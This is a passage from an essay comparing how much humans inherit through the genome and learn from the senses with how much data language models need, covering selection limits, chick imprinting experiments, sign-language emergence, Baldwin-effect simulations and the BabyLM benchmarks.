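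Worden calls MacKay's assumption that the effects of genes on fitness add up absurd. He argues that they multiply, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails. But multiplication alone doesn't support Worden's limit, because only the ranking of individuals matters in MacKay's model, and multiplying equal effects ranks them exactly as adding does. A stronger objection to MacKay's model is that some changes help only when several others are already in place. Such changes certainly exist, for example in protein folding. But many traits depend on large numbers of variants with small effects that roughly add up.

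Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain much of the disagreement. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of what evolution produces, compared with mutation and chance alone, and they prove that

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is now the size of the population and C measures how much fitness varies within it. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The limits of Kimura and Worden amount to C alone, so this one is looser by a factor of about N.

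A population of 100 with a single carrier of a new variant shows where the factor N comes from. If only the carrier reproduces, the variant takes over at once. This stores 6.6 bits and requires 6.6 bits of selection, measured on the same scale. Selection can also be so weak that it only slightly improves the variant's odds, and the variant's share changes almost entirely by chance. The variant will probably still vanish, and the information stored is tiny, but it can be up to 100 times as much per unit of selection as in the first case. A genome has room for millions of variants under such weak selection.

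With plausible numbers for humans, Hledík and colleagues' limit allows about 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could add up to a tenth of the genome's capacity. They doubt that evolution went that fast, since some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed. The true speed is unknown, and Worden's limit may be closer to it for complicated organs whose parts must all fit together.

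Selection also has to preserve the information it has stored, because copying errors keep damaging it. Mammals make about one error per 100 million DNA letters per generation. Computer simulations did not support one proposed limit on how much selection can maintain, about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog essay that starts from Worden's limit, derives this figure from the error rate by reasoning that each error takes one death to remove. Here too, weak selection needs only small differences in fitness. In a simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of just 40 maintained 88 bits spread over 1,000 sites, with less than a tenth of a bit at each, while fitness hardly varied between individuals.

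### How much fits in the genome

The genome's size limits how much information it can hold, however fast natural selection adds it. Human DNA is about 3.1 billion letters long, with four possible letters at each position. Specifying one of four letters takes 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

Much of that shows no sign of selection. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that selection constrains 8.2 per cent of the human genome, which would come to about 64 megabytes at 2 bits per letter. This rough figure may be too high. Hledík and colleagues point out that the constrained regions probably hold less than 2 bits per letter, because different sequences can often do the same job. It may also be too low, because the remaining DNA could hold a good deal of information in total, spread too thinly for tests to detect selection at any one place.

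A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ nerve cells (neurons) and 10¹⁴ connections between them (synapses). The neuroscientist Anthony Zador explains in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Listing the target of every synapse would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the entire genome can hold. *Lost in translation* assumes only one bit per synapse, which still comes to some 16,000 times the genome's capacity, and concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone.

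The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to specify which of its neurons connect. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of connected pairs needs only about 91,000 bits, and the genome can hold some 200 million. The wiring is in fact nearly identical from one worm to the next.

A large brain has to grow by rules. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size, but a brain wired that way would not do much. More useful rules depend on the chemical markers on neurons' surfaces. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a plain table of the mouse brain's connections would fill about 10 terabytes, and describes how a brain could grow without one. As cells divide, related cells end up near each other with similar patterns of gene activity. This creates gradients across the tissue that growing nerve fibres can follow over long distances.

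### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between the small genome and the large brain a "genomic bottleneck". He argues that a spider can hunt as soon as it hatches because most of that ability evolved earlier and was passed on through the small genome. He also thinks the bottleneck may help, because a genome with no room for details can keep only widely applicable rules, which should suit new situations better. He argues that evolution could have given us a bigger genome, since the marbled lungfish has one over 40 times the size of ours. That is weak evidence, because repeated sequences make up most of the lungfish's extra DNA.

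Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small network as the "genome" of a large one. Every neuron in the large network had a label made of ones and zeros. The small network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair built the large network.

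The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, and then rebuilt the large network from the small one. In the first task, recognising handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times. Guessing would get 10 per cent of the digits right, and full training gets about 98 per cent. A large network with 636,010 adjustable numbers, built from a small one with 1,973 (a 322-fold compression), got 94 per cent right before any training of its own. With 1,038-fold compression, the score was still 79 per cent.

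Harder tasks gave similar results. With 92-fold compression, a network that sorted colour photographs into ten categories was 76 per cent accurate at the outset, compared with 89 per cent after full training. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression.

Some of the results support Zador's view that a bottleneck keeps what is general. Simulated cheetahs trained in the ordinary way often found odd ways to move, such as gliding on their backs. Cheetahs that started from a genome compressed only about fivefold ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. A genome from the photograph task also helped a network learn to read house numbers, but one from the digit task made a network slower at learning to recognize pictures of clothes.

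In the photograph task, the compressed networks started with better performance than networks with random starting weights, but then improved along the same curve. Inheritance in that test did not provide a better way of learning, which would matter most for explaining a scientist. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method also differs from evolution in an important way, because what each large network learned went back into its genome, whereas an animal's learning does not change the DNA it passes on. Compression by factors of hundreds or thousands is also still far short of 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues show that the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger brains might compress better, but nobody has shown that performance would hold up at that scale.

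### Whether so little can matter

The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while developers train language models on trillions of words, which take up thousands of times as much space. If knowledge were all that counted, what people inherit would be negligible by comparison.

But a genome is more like the program that trains a model than like the text or the finished weights. Such programs can be very short. Programmers have written complete training code for small language models in a few hundred lines, and Zador gives the example of Go, where the brief instruction "find the network that plays as well as possible" has an enormous result. A short description can also be highly selected, since 100 bits are enough to single out one possibility from 10³⁰. Even Worden's 12 kilobytes could have made a large difference to the human brain if they changed how long it grows or how readily it learns.

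A short program depends on whatever runs it. Training code needs a compiler and a library of mathematical routines, and DNA needs a living egg cell. Comparing the size of the genome with the size of the training code leaves out what each needs to run, although the mother's genome specified most of the egg's machinery.

The reply shows that a small genome could specify a powerful learner. Whether ours does so depends on what newborns can do. The genome's size also limits how much knowledge it can hold. Sixty-four megabytes would store the text of perhaps sixty long novels, and that space has to cover the liver and the immune system too. This leaves no room for a detailed picture of the world, and selection could not store facts that made no difference to reproduction. None of Oppenheimer's ancestors had more children because they understood curved spacetime, so although his genome could have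 helped make him capable of solving the problem of the collapsing star, it cannot have contained the solution.

### Where "training data" misleads

Natural selection is a source of training data in the broad sense, but it does not provide examples with the right answers attached. MacKay describes an animal that, because of a defect in one protein, might have two grandchildren instead of four. The number of grandchildren is the only feedback, and it includes no description of the defect. By contrast, when developers train a language model, every word of text yields a correction for every weight.

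Most of this feedback is also repetition. MacKay supposes a population of a billion in which each individual receives about 2 bits of feedback, for a total of 8 × 10¹⁴ bits over 400,000 generations. If the species gains 1 bit per generation, it keeps only 400,000 of those bits. In his model, doubling the population wouldn't double the gain, because selection would remove the same defects twice as often.

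Zador compares evolution to reinforcement learning, with the number of offspring as the reward. This comparison is much closer, but the reward arrives roughly once per lifetime and depends on everything the animal did and on a good deal of luck. The reward is also for reproduction, not accuracy, so a false inherited expectation can spread if animals that act on it leave more descendants. Lorenz's argument that our ways of ordering experience must fit the world is therefore strongest for things our ancestors regularly dealt with, such as falling rocks, and gives no guarantee about atoms or black holes.

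The genome also doesn't record what animals learned during their lives. An ancestor may have spent forty years learning where to find water, but selection passed on only the genes of those who survived. Selection could favour people who learned such things quickly, and over many generations that may have made some of the learning unnecessary (the Baldwin effect). Children still had to learn where the water was through example or speech.

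## What inheritance gives a newborn learner

The genome is too small to hold a detailed picture of the world, so a newborn inherits little information. That information could include facts, such as what a hawk looks like, an inductive bias, such as an expectation that things move smoothly, or a better way of learning, such as a rule for changing the connections between neurons. A fact helps only where it is true, while a better way of learning might help with any subject, including physics.

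What a newborn inherits is easier to study in chicks than in human babies, who can do very little for months and whose visual experience researchers can't fully control. Chicks walk within a day of hatching, and researchers can decide exactly what they see.

### Chicks and transformers in the same room

Justin Wood of Indiana University hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone between two display screens. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to something they see early in life (imprinting), so Wood could test recognition by showing this object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. The chicks spent more time with their own object even when they saw it from 11 new ranges of view. The task was hard because turning an object could change the image more than replacing it with the other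 object did.

*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) tested whether chicks would need to hatch knowing a good deal about objects. A vision transformer applies the network design behind language models to images cut into small squares. The researchers rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a video-game engine, moved a simulated animal around it, and recorded 80,000 small images from its point of view for each of four rearing conditions. At ten images a second, that is a little over two hours of visual experience. The images had no labels. Training pushed the network to represent images from the same 0.3 seconds similarly and other images differently. This works because images taken moments apart probably show the same thing.

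The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to use its internal descriptions to tell the two objects apart. The transformers did at least as well as the chicks, and they improved steadily with the number of images. A convolutional network, whose design assumes that neighbouring parts of an image belong together, scored about 7 per cent higher. This spatial assumption therefore helps, but the transformers did not need it to match the chicks.

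The comparison favoured the machines in that the classifier learned from labelled images of both objects, usually covering 11 of the 12 ranges of view, while the chicks had no labels. But the networks scored well above chance even when the classifier was trained on only one range, and so did a version without labels. The amounts of data are hard to match. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, if it learns ten times a second and sleeps half the time. The network was trained on fewer images, but 100 times on each. A chick also has to gather its own views, and presumably inherits the urge to do so, whereas the researchers gave the network its images in a fixed order.

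The experiment shows that a fairly general learner can pick up object recognition from very little, provided it links each moment to the next and its images come from a moving body, but not that chicks do it this way. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* concludes that, because of how laboratories select networks, the networks' success with language can't show how little a learner needs at birth. Settling the matter would require picking learners at random from those with no special bias for language and showing that they learn as children do from the same input. The same objection applies to vision, because engineers adopted vision transformers for their success at recognising objects.

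### An expectation that experience did not change

Object recognition may need little inherited knowledge, but chicks also expect an object to keep existing when it is out of sight. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised eight chicks for four days with one virtual object and nothing that could hide it. Then two virtual screens rose from the floor and the object moved behind one. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near that screen than the other. In a harder version, one screen slid to the middle, covered the object and carried it away, and seven of the eight chicks went to the right place.

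The second experiment tried to teach chicks the opposite. Four chicks grew up watching an object go behind one of two screens and come back from behind the same one. Four others always saw it come back from behind the other screen, as if it had teleported. Both patterns were equally predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events, but all eight still searched where the object had disappeared. A bias lets a learner go beyond its data but also limits what it can learn, and Wood and colleagues found both effects.

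The researchers used only four chicks per world, though they tested each one many times. A simpler habit of going to where the object was last visible would also explain the second experiment, though not the version with the moving screen. Experience also affects the expectation. In earlier studies, chicks raised with objects that moved in visible jumps became worse at finding hidden ones.

### Practice before hatching

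The chicks in these experiments had seen nothing before they hatched, but waves of activity sweep across the retina before birth or hatching, without any light. Each wave is a connected patch that moves smoothly, much as an object does. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained vision transformers on up to 160,000 images of waves simulated with settings measured in chicks. The untrained networks had none of the organisation that neuroscientists find in newborn visual systems. After training, their early layers were sensitive to the direction of edges, later layers grouped objects by shape rather than colour, and each layer drew on a larger part of the image than the one before. None of this organisation appeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the images.

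The cells that produce the waves grow from inherited information, and natural selection may well have shaped the waves themselves. Pandey and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. The genome is better described as supplying both a learner and a source of practice data for it. This would take far less space in the genome than a list of connections, and it makes it harder to separate what is innate from what is learned. A chick could learn in the egg that things move smoothly, and every healthy chick would hatch with the same expectation. Evolution would have supplied the training data, but the chick's brain would still have had to learn from them.

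### A language that children made more regular

Human inheritance is harder to isolate, and the best-known natural experiment concerns language. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans lived among hearing relatives and used gestures that their families understood. Then a school in Managua brought many deaf children together. The teachers focused on spoken Spanish, with little success, but the children began signing to one another. Each new group of pupils learned from the older ones, and a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language, emerged.

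Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek studied Nicaraguan Sign Language in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004). They showed people a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a steep street, and asked them to describe it. Rolling is the manner of the movement and down is its path. Hearing Nicaraguans gestured as they spoke, showing manner and path in a single movement, as in the real event. The first group of deaf pupils mostly did the same. Pupils who had joined as children in later years mostly made separate signs for rolling and descending, one after the other. Some repeated the first sign at the end (roll, descend, roll), which made clear that both signs belonged to a single event.

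This would be odd if children only copied, because a single gesture resembles the event more closely and most of the people they learned from used that form. According to the nativist reading, children already expect a language to consist of separate units that combine, and they impose this structure on input that lacks it. The difference between the groups supports this reading. Older signers were in contact with the younger ones and had the same need to communicate, but they mostly kept the older form, so something about learning as a child seems to matter.

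The other reading is that general learning and repeated transmission are enough. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory* (2008), Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught adults made-up words for moving coloured shapes. They tested each learner on both familiar and new shapes, then taught the answers to the next person. When they also removed words with more than one meaning, the words developed separate parts for colour, shape and motion within ten rounds, although no participant had tried to design anything. A word made of reusable parts is easier to guess, so it is more likely to survive being passed on. The age difference might also have a general cause. Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children's limited memory helps them learn language because it makes them take in small pieces rather than wholes.

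Kirby's participants already spoke a language and could have applied its patterns, so the experiment doesn't rule out a bias specific to language. The Nicaraguan case shows that children added structure that was rare in the signing they saw, but we can't tell from it whether that structure came from a special capacity for grammar. It also shows that inheritance alone was not enough to produce a full language. Deaf children who grow up apart from other signers invent gestures with some structure, but the full language in Nicaragua required a community and several waves of learners.

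### How learning can guide evolution

If children inherit something that makes them learn faster, natural selection must have produced it without any record of what their ancestors learned. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan used a simulation of the Baldwin effect to show how this could happen.

Each simulated organism has 20 genes, and each gene controls one connection in a small neural network. A gene can fix the connection as present, fix it as absent, or leave it open for learning. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations of connections gives any advantage, and an organism with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right. Without learning, selection would have almost no differences in fitness to act on, because only about one random organism in a million would do better than the rest.

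At the start, each gene has a one in two chance of being open, one in four of being right and one in four of being wrong. An organism gets 1,000 learning trials in its life. In each trial it sets its open connections at random, and it stops if it finds the good setting. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 + 19n/1000

where n is the number of trials it has left. An organism that never finds the good setting scores 1, one that finds it after 400 trials scores 12.4, and one born with it scores 20.

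About three organisms in a thousand start with no wrong genes, and roughly one in six of those will find the answer during its life. That makes about one organism in 1,800, compared with one in a million without learning. The successful organism passes on its genes but not the setting it discovered. With k open connections, the search takes 2^k trials on average, so each open gene that becomes a right one halves the search and leaves more trials at the end. Selection can therefore favor genes that are close to the answer, whereas without learning it could favor only the complete answer.

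In the simulation, wrong genes nearly disappeared within a few dozen generations, but many genes that left connections open to learning remained, partly because selection weakens as learning gets easier. An organism with five open connections needs about 32 trials and scores 19.4, only 3 per cent less than one born with the answer. Inman Harvey later attributed much of the rest of this effect to genetic drift. The result also depends on a fixed target and on organisms that can recognise success, which amounts to giving them a perfect verifier.

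*Relocating Nonlinearity* (Le, 2026) suggests that the last step, in which a learned ability becomes inborn, is often missing. The study used genetic programming, in which computer programs evolve by mutation and recombination. Each program passed its output to a separate learner, which started afresh for every program, so no program inherited anything the learner had found. In one task, the inputs were +1 or −1, and the system had to decide whether an even number of four particular inputs were −1. A program can solve this alone by multiplying the four inputs. It can also add them, which is much easier for evolution to find but doesn't give the answer by itself. The sum takes five values (−4, −2, 0, 2 and 4), for which the right answers alternate between yes and no, and a learner can easily memorise that pattern.

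Across 63 combinations of problem and learner, the programs' innate ability caught up with learned ability in only four, and three of those had no separate learner. The gap between innate and learned ability widened in 44. With one learner on the four-input task, accuracy after learning rose from 71 to 100 per cent while innate accuracy fell from 71 to 39. Le attributes this to an effect Giles Mayley described in 1996, in which learning shields genes from selection because an organism that can learn something has less need to be born with it.

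The results of the two simulations conflict less than they seem to. Each trial left Hinton and Nowlan's organisms with fewer chances to reproduce, whereas Le scored programs only after learning, so learning did not lower their scores. For animals, the disadvantage of having to learn varies. A newborn antelope that had to learn to stand by trial and error would probably not survive, but a child can misname animals for years without harm. We should therefore expect selection to make an ability inborn when learning it is slow or dangerous, and otherwise to improve whatever makes it easy to learn. Le's programs evolved in the second way, since they inherited a useful way of presenting the problem to a learner.

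### Giving a network a head start

Engineers can do something similar on purpose. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; journal version 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to combine a strong bias with a flexible network. They started from a formula that gives a probability to every possible artificial language, meaning a set of strings that follow a rule such as "one or more copies of AB". Languages with shorter rules are more probable. They drew thousands of languages from this formula and used them for meta-learning.

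In each round, they copied the network, trained the copy on a few strings from one language, and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a fresh copy would have made fewer mistakes after the same training. Because the language changed from round to round, over many rounds these adjustments favored starting weights from which the network could learn any of the languages quickly, rather than weights that encoded knowledge of one particular language.

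McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 languages that were new to it. An identical network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many examples to reach a given score. The head start mattered less for real language. On 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, it reduced the network's uncertainty about the next word, measured roughly as the number of equally likely options, only from 19.75 to 19.67. It made more difference for a small network with one thirty-second of the text, reducing the figure from 57.4 to 51.2. One would expect this from a bias, which matters most when data are scarce.

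In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that the network acquired a prior. A prior covers many hypotheses and influences learning throughout, whereas starting weights are a single point that further training can move the network away from. The original experiments stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it increasingly memorised its examples and predicted new strings less well. They also tested the rule "some number of As, then the same number of Bs". After 1,000 examples, the network ended the string at the right point for up to 38 As but failed beyond that, while the Bayesian model that inspired the work had learned the exact rule.

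The criticism is sound, and inherited biases do differ in how well they withstand later experience. The network's head start faded with training, whereas the chicks' expectation survived thousands of counterexamples. Wood and colleagues speculate that chicks' brains may protect some early learning by becoming less changeable after a certain age. Whether or not the network's starting state counts as a "prior", it still reduced the number of examples needed tenfold. A good starting state can make a learner much faster without containing the answer to any problem it will meet. McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that people acquired their biases this way, and evolution had no neatly sampled set of languages to practise on.

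### Abilities that evolution did not select for

Unlike the abilities discussed so far, which helped our ancestors or could have, physics and advanced mathematics did not help them. Yet some people learn these subjects well, and that ability is the hardest to explain by inherited knowledge.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that evolution may well explain why people need so little practice at seeing and moving. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with excellent vision, and Sutskever believes he could recognise cars well enough for driving when he was five. Mathematics and programming are too new for evolution to explain how people learn them. If people learn reliably even there, he argued, they may "have just better machine learning, period". He thinks they have a robust sense of how well they are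 doing, so a learner driver notices mistakes without waiting for a teacher to score them. He also said that neurons might do more computation than we think, which would make the human advantage harder to copy.

Sutskever's argument is compatible with inheritance, since evolution is the obvious source of better learning machinery. If he is right, the most valuable thing we inherit is a general way of learning rather than a collection of biases about particular subjects. A machine could then have the same advantage if somebody found the method.

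Mathematics is new, but the abilities behind it are old, and number is the clearest example. Rosa Rugani and colleagues reported in *Arithmetic in Newborn Chicks* (2009) that chicks a few days old can keep track of which of two screens hides more objects, even when some objects move from one screen to the other. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians as they judged statements in fields such as topology and algebra. The active regions largely overlapped with those that respond to numbers and simple arithmetic, and mostly lay outside the language areas. The mathematicians still needed language to learn their subject, as well as the social abilities that let one person learn from another.

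Social abilities may also help more directly. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which cards to turn over to check a rule. None chose correctly when the rule linked letters and numbers, but nearly three quarters did when a rule with the same logic said that beer drinkers must be over 19. This looks like an inherited talent for spotting cheats, but the students also had plenty of experience with drinking laws, so a good general learner might have shown the same pattern.

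The idea of reuse is informative only if it predicts which new subjects people will find easy. It predicts that people will struggle where old intuitions mislead them, as they do with quantum mechanics. But a general learner with a lifetime of experience with ordinary objects would struggle there too.

Sutskever's argument also assumes that people are good at learning mathematics. They seem to need far fewer examples than machines do, but most study it for ten years at school and never reach calculus. Those who go further rely on notation and methods that took other people centuries to develop, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from being good learners. Inherited biases about space and number and a better general learning rule may each explain part of people's ability. McCoy and Griffiths suggest testing such explanations by giving identical networks different inherited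 biases, training them on the kind of data people receive, and seeing which learns most like a person. For mathematics, one network could start with biases about space and number and another with only a better general learning rule. If the first needed as many lessons as an ordinary network, the idea that people reuse these biases to learn mathematics would look much less convincing.

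## What a person learns from the senses and from other people

People learn everything they know but didn't inherit through their senses or from other people. Whether this amounts to far less data than a language model is trained on depends on what one counts. Some people believe it does, and conclude that humans must have a way of learning that machines lack.

### Counting words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. An English-speaking child has heard roughly that many by early adolescence, or about 21,000 a day for thirteen years. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its 2026 model V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, which are words and fragments of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so the model was trained on about 240,000 times as many words as the child has heard.

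This ratio is a poor measure of learning ability, though. DeepSeek wanted the best possible product and had no reason to minimize the text it used. The text also covers much more than a child learns. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage, Deepseek* mentions an emphasis on multilingual data, scientific papers and technical reports, and no person could match the range of subjects such a model covers. A fairer comparison would train a machine on as many words as a child hears and test it on what children can do, although words are only a small part of what a child takes in.

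### Counting what the eyes send

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, made this point with some arithmetic in early 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second:

57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

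He estimated that the largest language models of the time were trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, so the child had received about fifty times as much data. In later talks he lowered the rate to one byte per fibre per second, which gives 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. That is close to the size of DeepSeek's corpus, if a token is about three bytes. The lower rate fits the laboratory evidence better. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or a little over a megabyte.

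LeCun concludes that machines should learn from video as well as text. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns from video, learned to move specific objects it had never seen, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

But these figures measure how much the nerve can carry, and most of what it carries is repetition. Someone who stares at a wall for an hour receives gigabytes of data but learns nothing. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the raw rate meaningless for this reason, and notes that attempts to measure an image's content usually give the equivalent of a few hundred or thousand tokens. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour, from typing to solving puzzles, carries only about 10 bits a second, or 72 megabytes over four years of waking life.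 This total is more than ten million times smaller than the one based on the nerve's capacity, but neither measures how much a child had to learn from, since one includes repetition and the other covers only output.

### People who have never seen

People who are blind from birth allow a more direct test. The optic nerves have about two million fibres, compared with some 60,000 for hearing and perhaps 230,000 for touch, so a blind child lacks input from about seven eighths of these fibres. Blind children without other disabilities still generally score in the normal range on tests of verbal intelligence. They should fall far behind if understanding depended on the total number of bytes received.

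Blind people learn a good deal about sight. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl named Kelli in their 1985 book *Language and Experience*. When someone told three-year-old Kelli to look up, she kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. She had worked out that "look" means to explore, by whatever means one uses, and she distinguished it from "touch". In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted adults to sort animals by appearance. The two groups agreed well about shape and much less about colour. If blind people just remembered what others told them, we would expect more agreement about colour, which is easier to put into words than shape. They seem to infer much of what they aren't told from the kind of animal it is.

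Gwern makes the same argument from blindness against the bandwidth explanation, but gives no data and treats deaf and blind people together, although their cases differ. Deafness removes less than 3 per cent of the nerve fibres in this count. Deaf children whose families sign to them develop language normally, but those who have no language they can perceive suffer lasting harm. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues studied deaf adults who had learned American Sign Language at school age. Those who had gone deaf after learning to speak were good at judging its grammar, while those who had had almost no language in early childhood were much worse, even after decades of signing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that the first group of Nicaraguan Sign Language users, by then adults, often failed to predict that somebody with a false belief would act on it, which most hearing children can do by the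 age of five. These signers did better two years later, after they had learned more signs for thinking and knowing.

So a small amount of language seems to matter more for understanding than an enormous amount of visual data. But a blind child still isn't comparable to a language model. At one byte per fibre per second, hearing and touch alone would deliver about 17 terabytes in four years, while 100 million words take up less than one gigabyte. Blind children also handle objects and move around. Their development shows that the quantity of sensory data can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much a person needs some contact with the physical world.

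### Choosing what to experience

Children can also choose what to pick up, look at or ask about, whereas a model in pretraining reads whatever its developers supply. In principle, choice can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a chemist knows that a melting point lies within a range of 1,024 degrees and wants to find it to within one degree. If the chemist always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test halves that range, and ten tests are enough. If the temperatures are chosen at random, the range that remains after n tests averages about 2 × 1,024/n degrees, so the chemist needs about 2,000 tests for the same precision.

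Some experiments suggest that animals and babies benefit from choosing what they do. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten walked around the drum, pulling another in a small basket connected to it by bars. The two saw much the same things, but only the kittens that had walked went on to avoid a steep drop. The others recovered after a couple of days of moving freely. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-old babies a ball that seemed to roll through a solid wall. These babies then learned new facts about the ball more readily than babies who had seen the wall stop it, and they banged it on the table as if to check whether it was solid.

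Gwern doubts that any of this explains the gap. Children watch the same video hundreds of times, and they seem to explore a new game largely at random, so an adult would learn it much faster. These observations are casual, but they count against the idea that children choose their data near-optimally. The chemist's advantage also depends on every answer eliminating half of the possibilities, and few questions about language or people are like that. The experiments show that choosing data helps, but not how much of the gap it could close.

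### Machines on a child's share

Another approach is to train a machine on what a child sees and hears. An Australian boy named Sam wore a head camera for a couple of hours a week from six months old until just after his second birthday. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of this video. The recordings covered about 1 per cent of his waking hours and contained about a quarter of a million spoken words. Training pushed the network to give a high matching score to a video frame and words from the same moment, and a low score to those from different moments.

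The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the recordings. It chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a network that had learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67 per cent. So a learner with no special knowledge of language can connect common nouns to objects using a small sample of one child's life. Human transcribers had helped the network by dividing the speech into words. Sam had also helped by choosing what the network saw, since he turned his head towards whatever interested him.

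Nouns are easier to learn than grammar, which has been central to the argument about innate knowledge. Every year since 2023, the BabyLM competition has tested how much grammar a network can learn from about as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, like "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

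*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the strongest models from several years of this research. The best scored 81 per cent on the BLiMP grammar test after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, while individual people score close to 90. BLiMP mostly covers constructions that are common in any text, but linguists who believe in innate grammar have always based their case on rare ones. On a test of those rare constructions, a network trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent. It did barely better than chance on forming questions, and training on more words didn't help with that. Children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing perhaps 50 million words. They hear each sentence once, although they can remember it, whereas BabyLM models usually go through their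 text several times.

Networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as networks trained on as much text from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and networks learn differently, since a good model of a child ought to be sensitive to what children hear. The equal scores may also just mean that either source is enough to teach what BLiMP tests.

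Progress at this scale has been slow. In 2025 no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winning design, which averaged up to 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 58.4 for the best new entry (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the best scores in the new competition were about 81 per cent on BLiMP, which tests English, and about 82 and 79 per cent on the equivalent Dutch and Chinese tests.

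An AI system led the 10-million-word track in September 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* how their autonomous system, Qiushi Engine, read the literature, invented training methods and ran the experiments. One of its ideas was to hide more of the nearby words during training. If a story says that somebody moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model can often guess the next word from its neighbours and never learn to keep track of the key. The resulting model averaged 42.25 over nine measures, against 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. But the leading entries still scored only 17 to 29 per cent on following objects as they moved.

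Researchers have made larger gains by using more computation on the same text. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens but unlimited computation. Training on the same text many times normally makes a network memorise it. To prevent this, they made weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights towards zero, about thirty times as strong as usual, so that only patterns with repeated support survived. They also made the networks bigger and averaged the predictions of several. They estimated that these methods, taken to their limit, would match ordinary training on about five times as much text. That is a large improvement, but it gives no reason to think that models can match children's efficiency.

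### Is it the way developers train?

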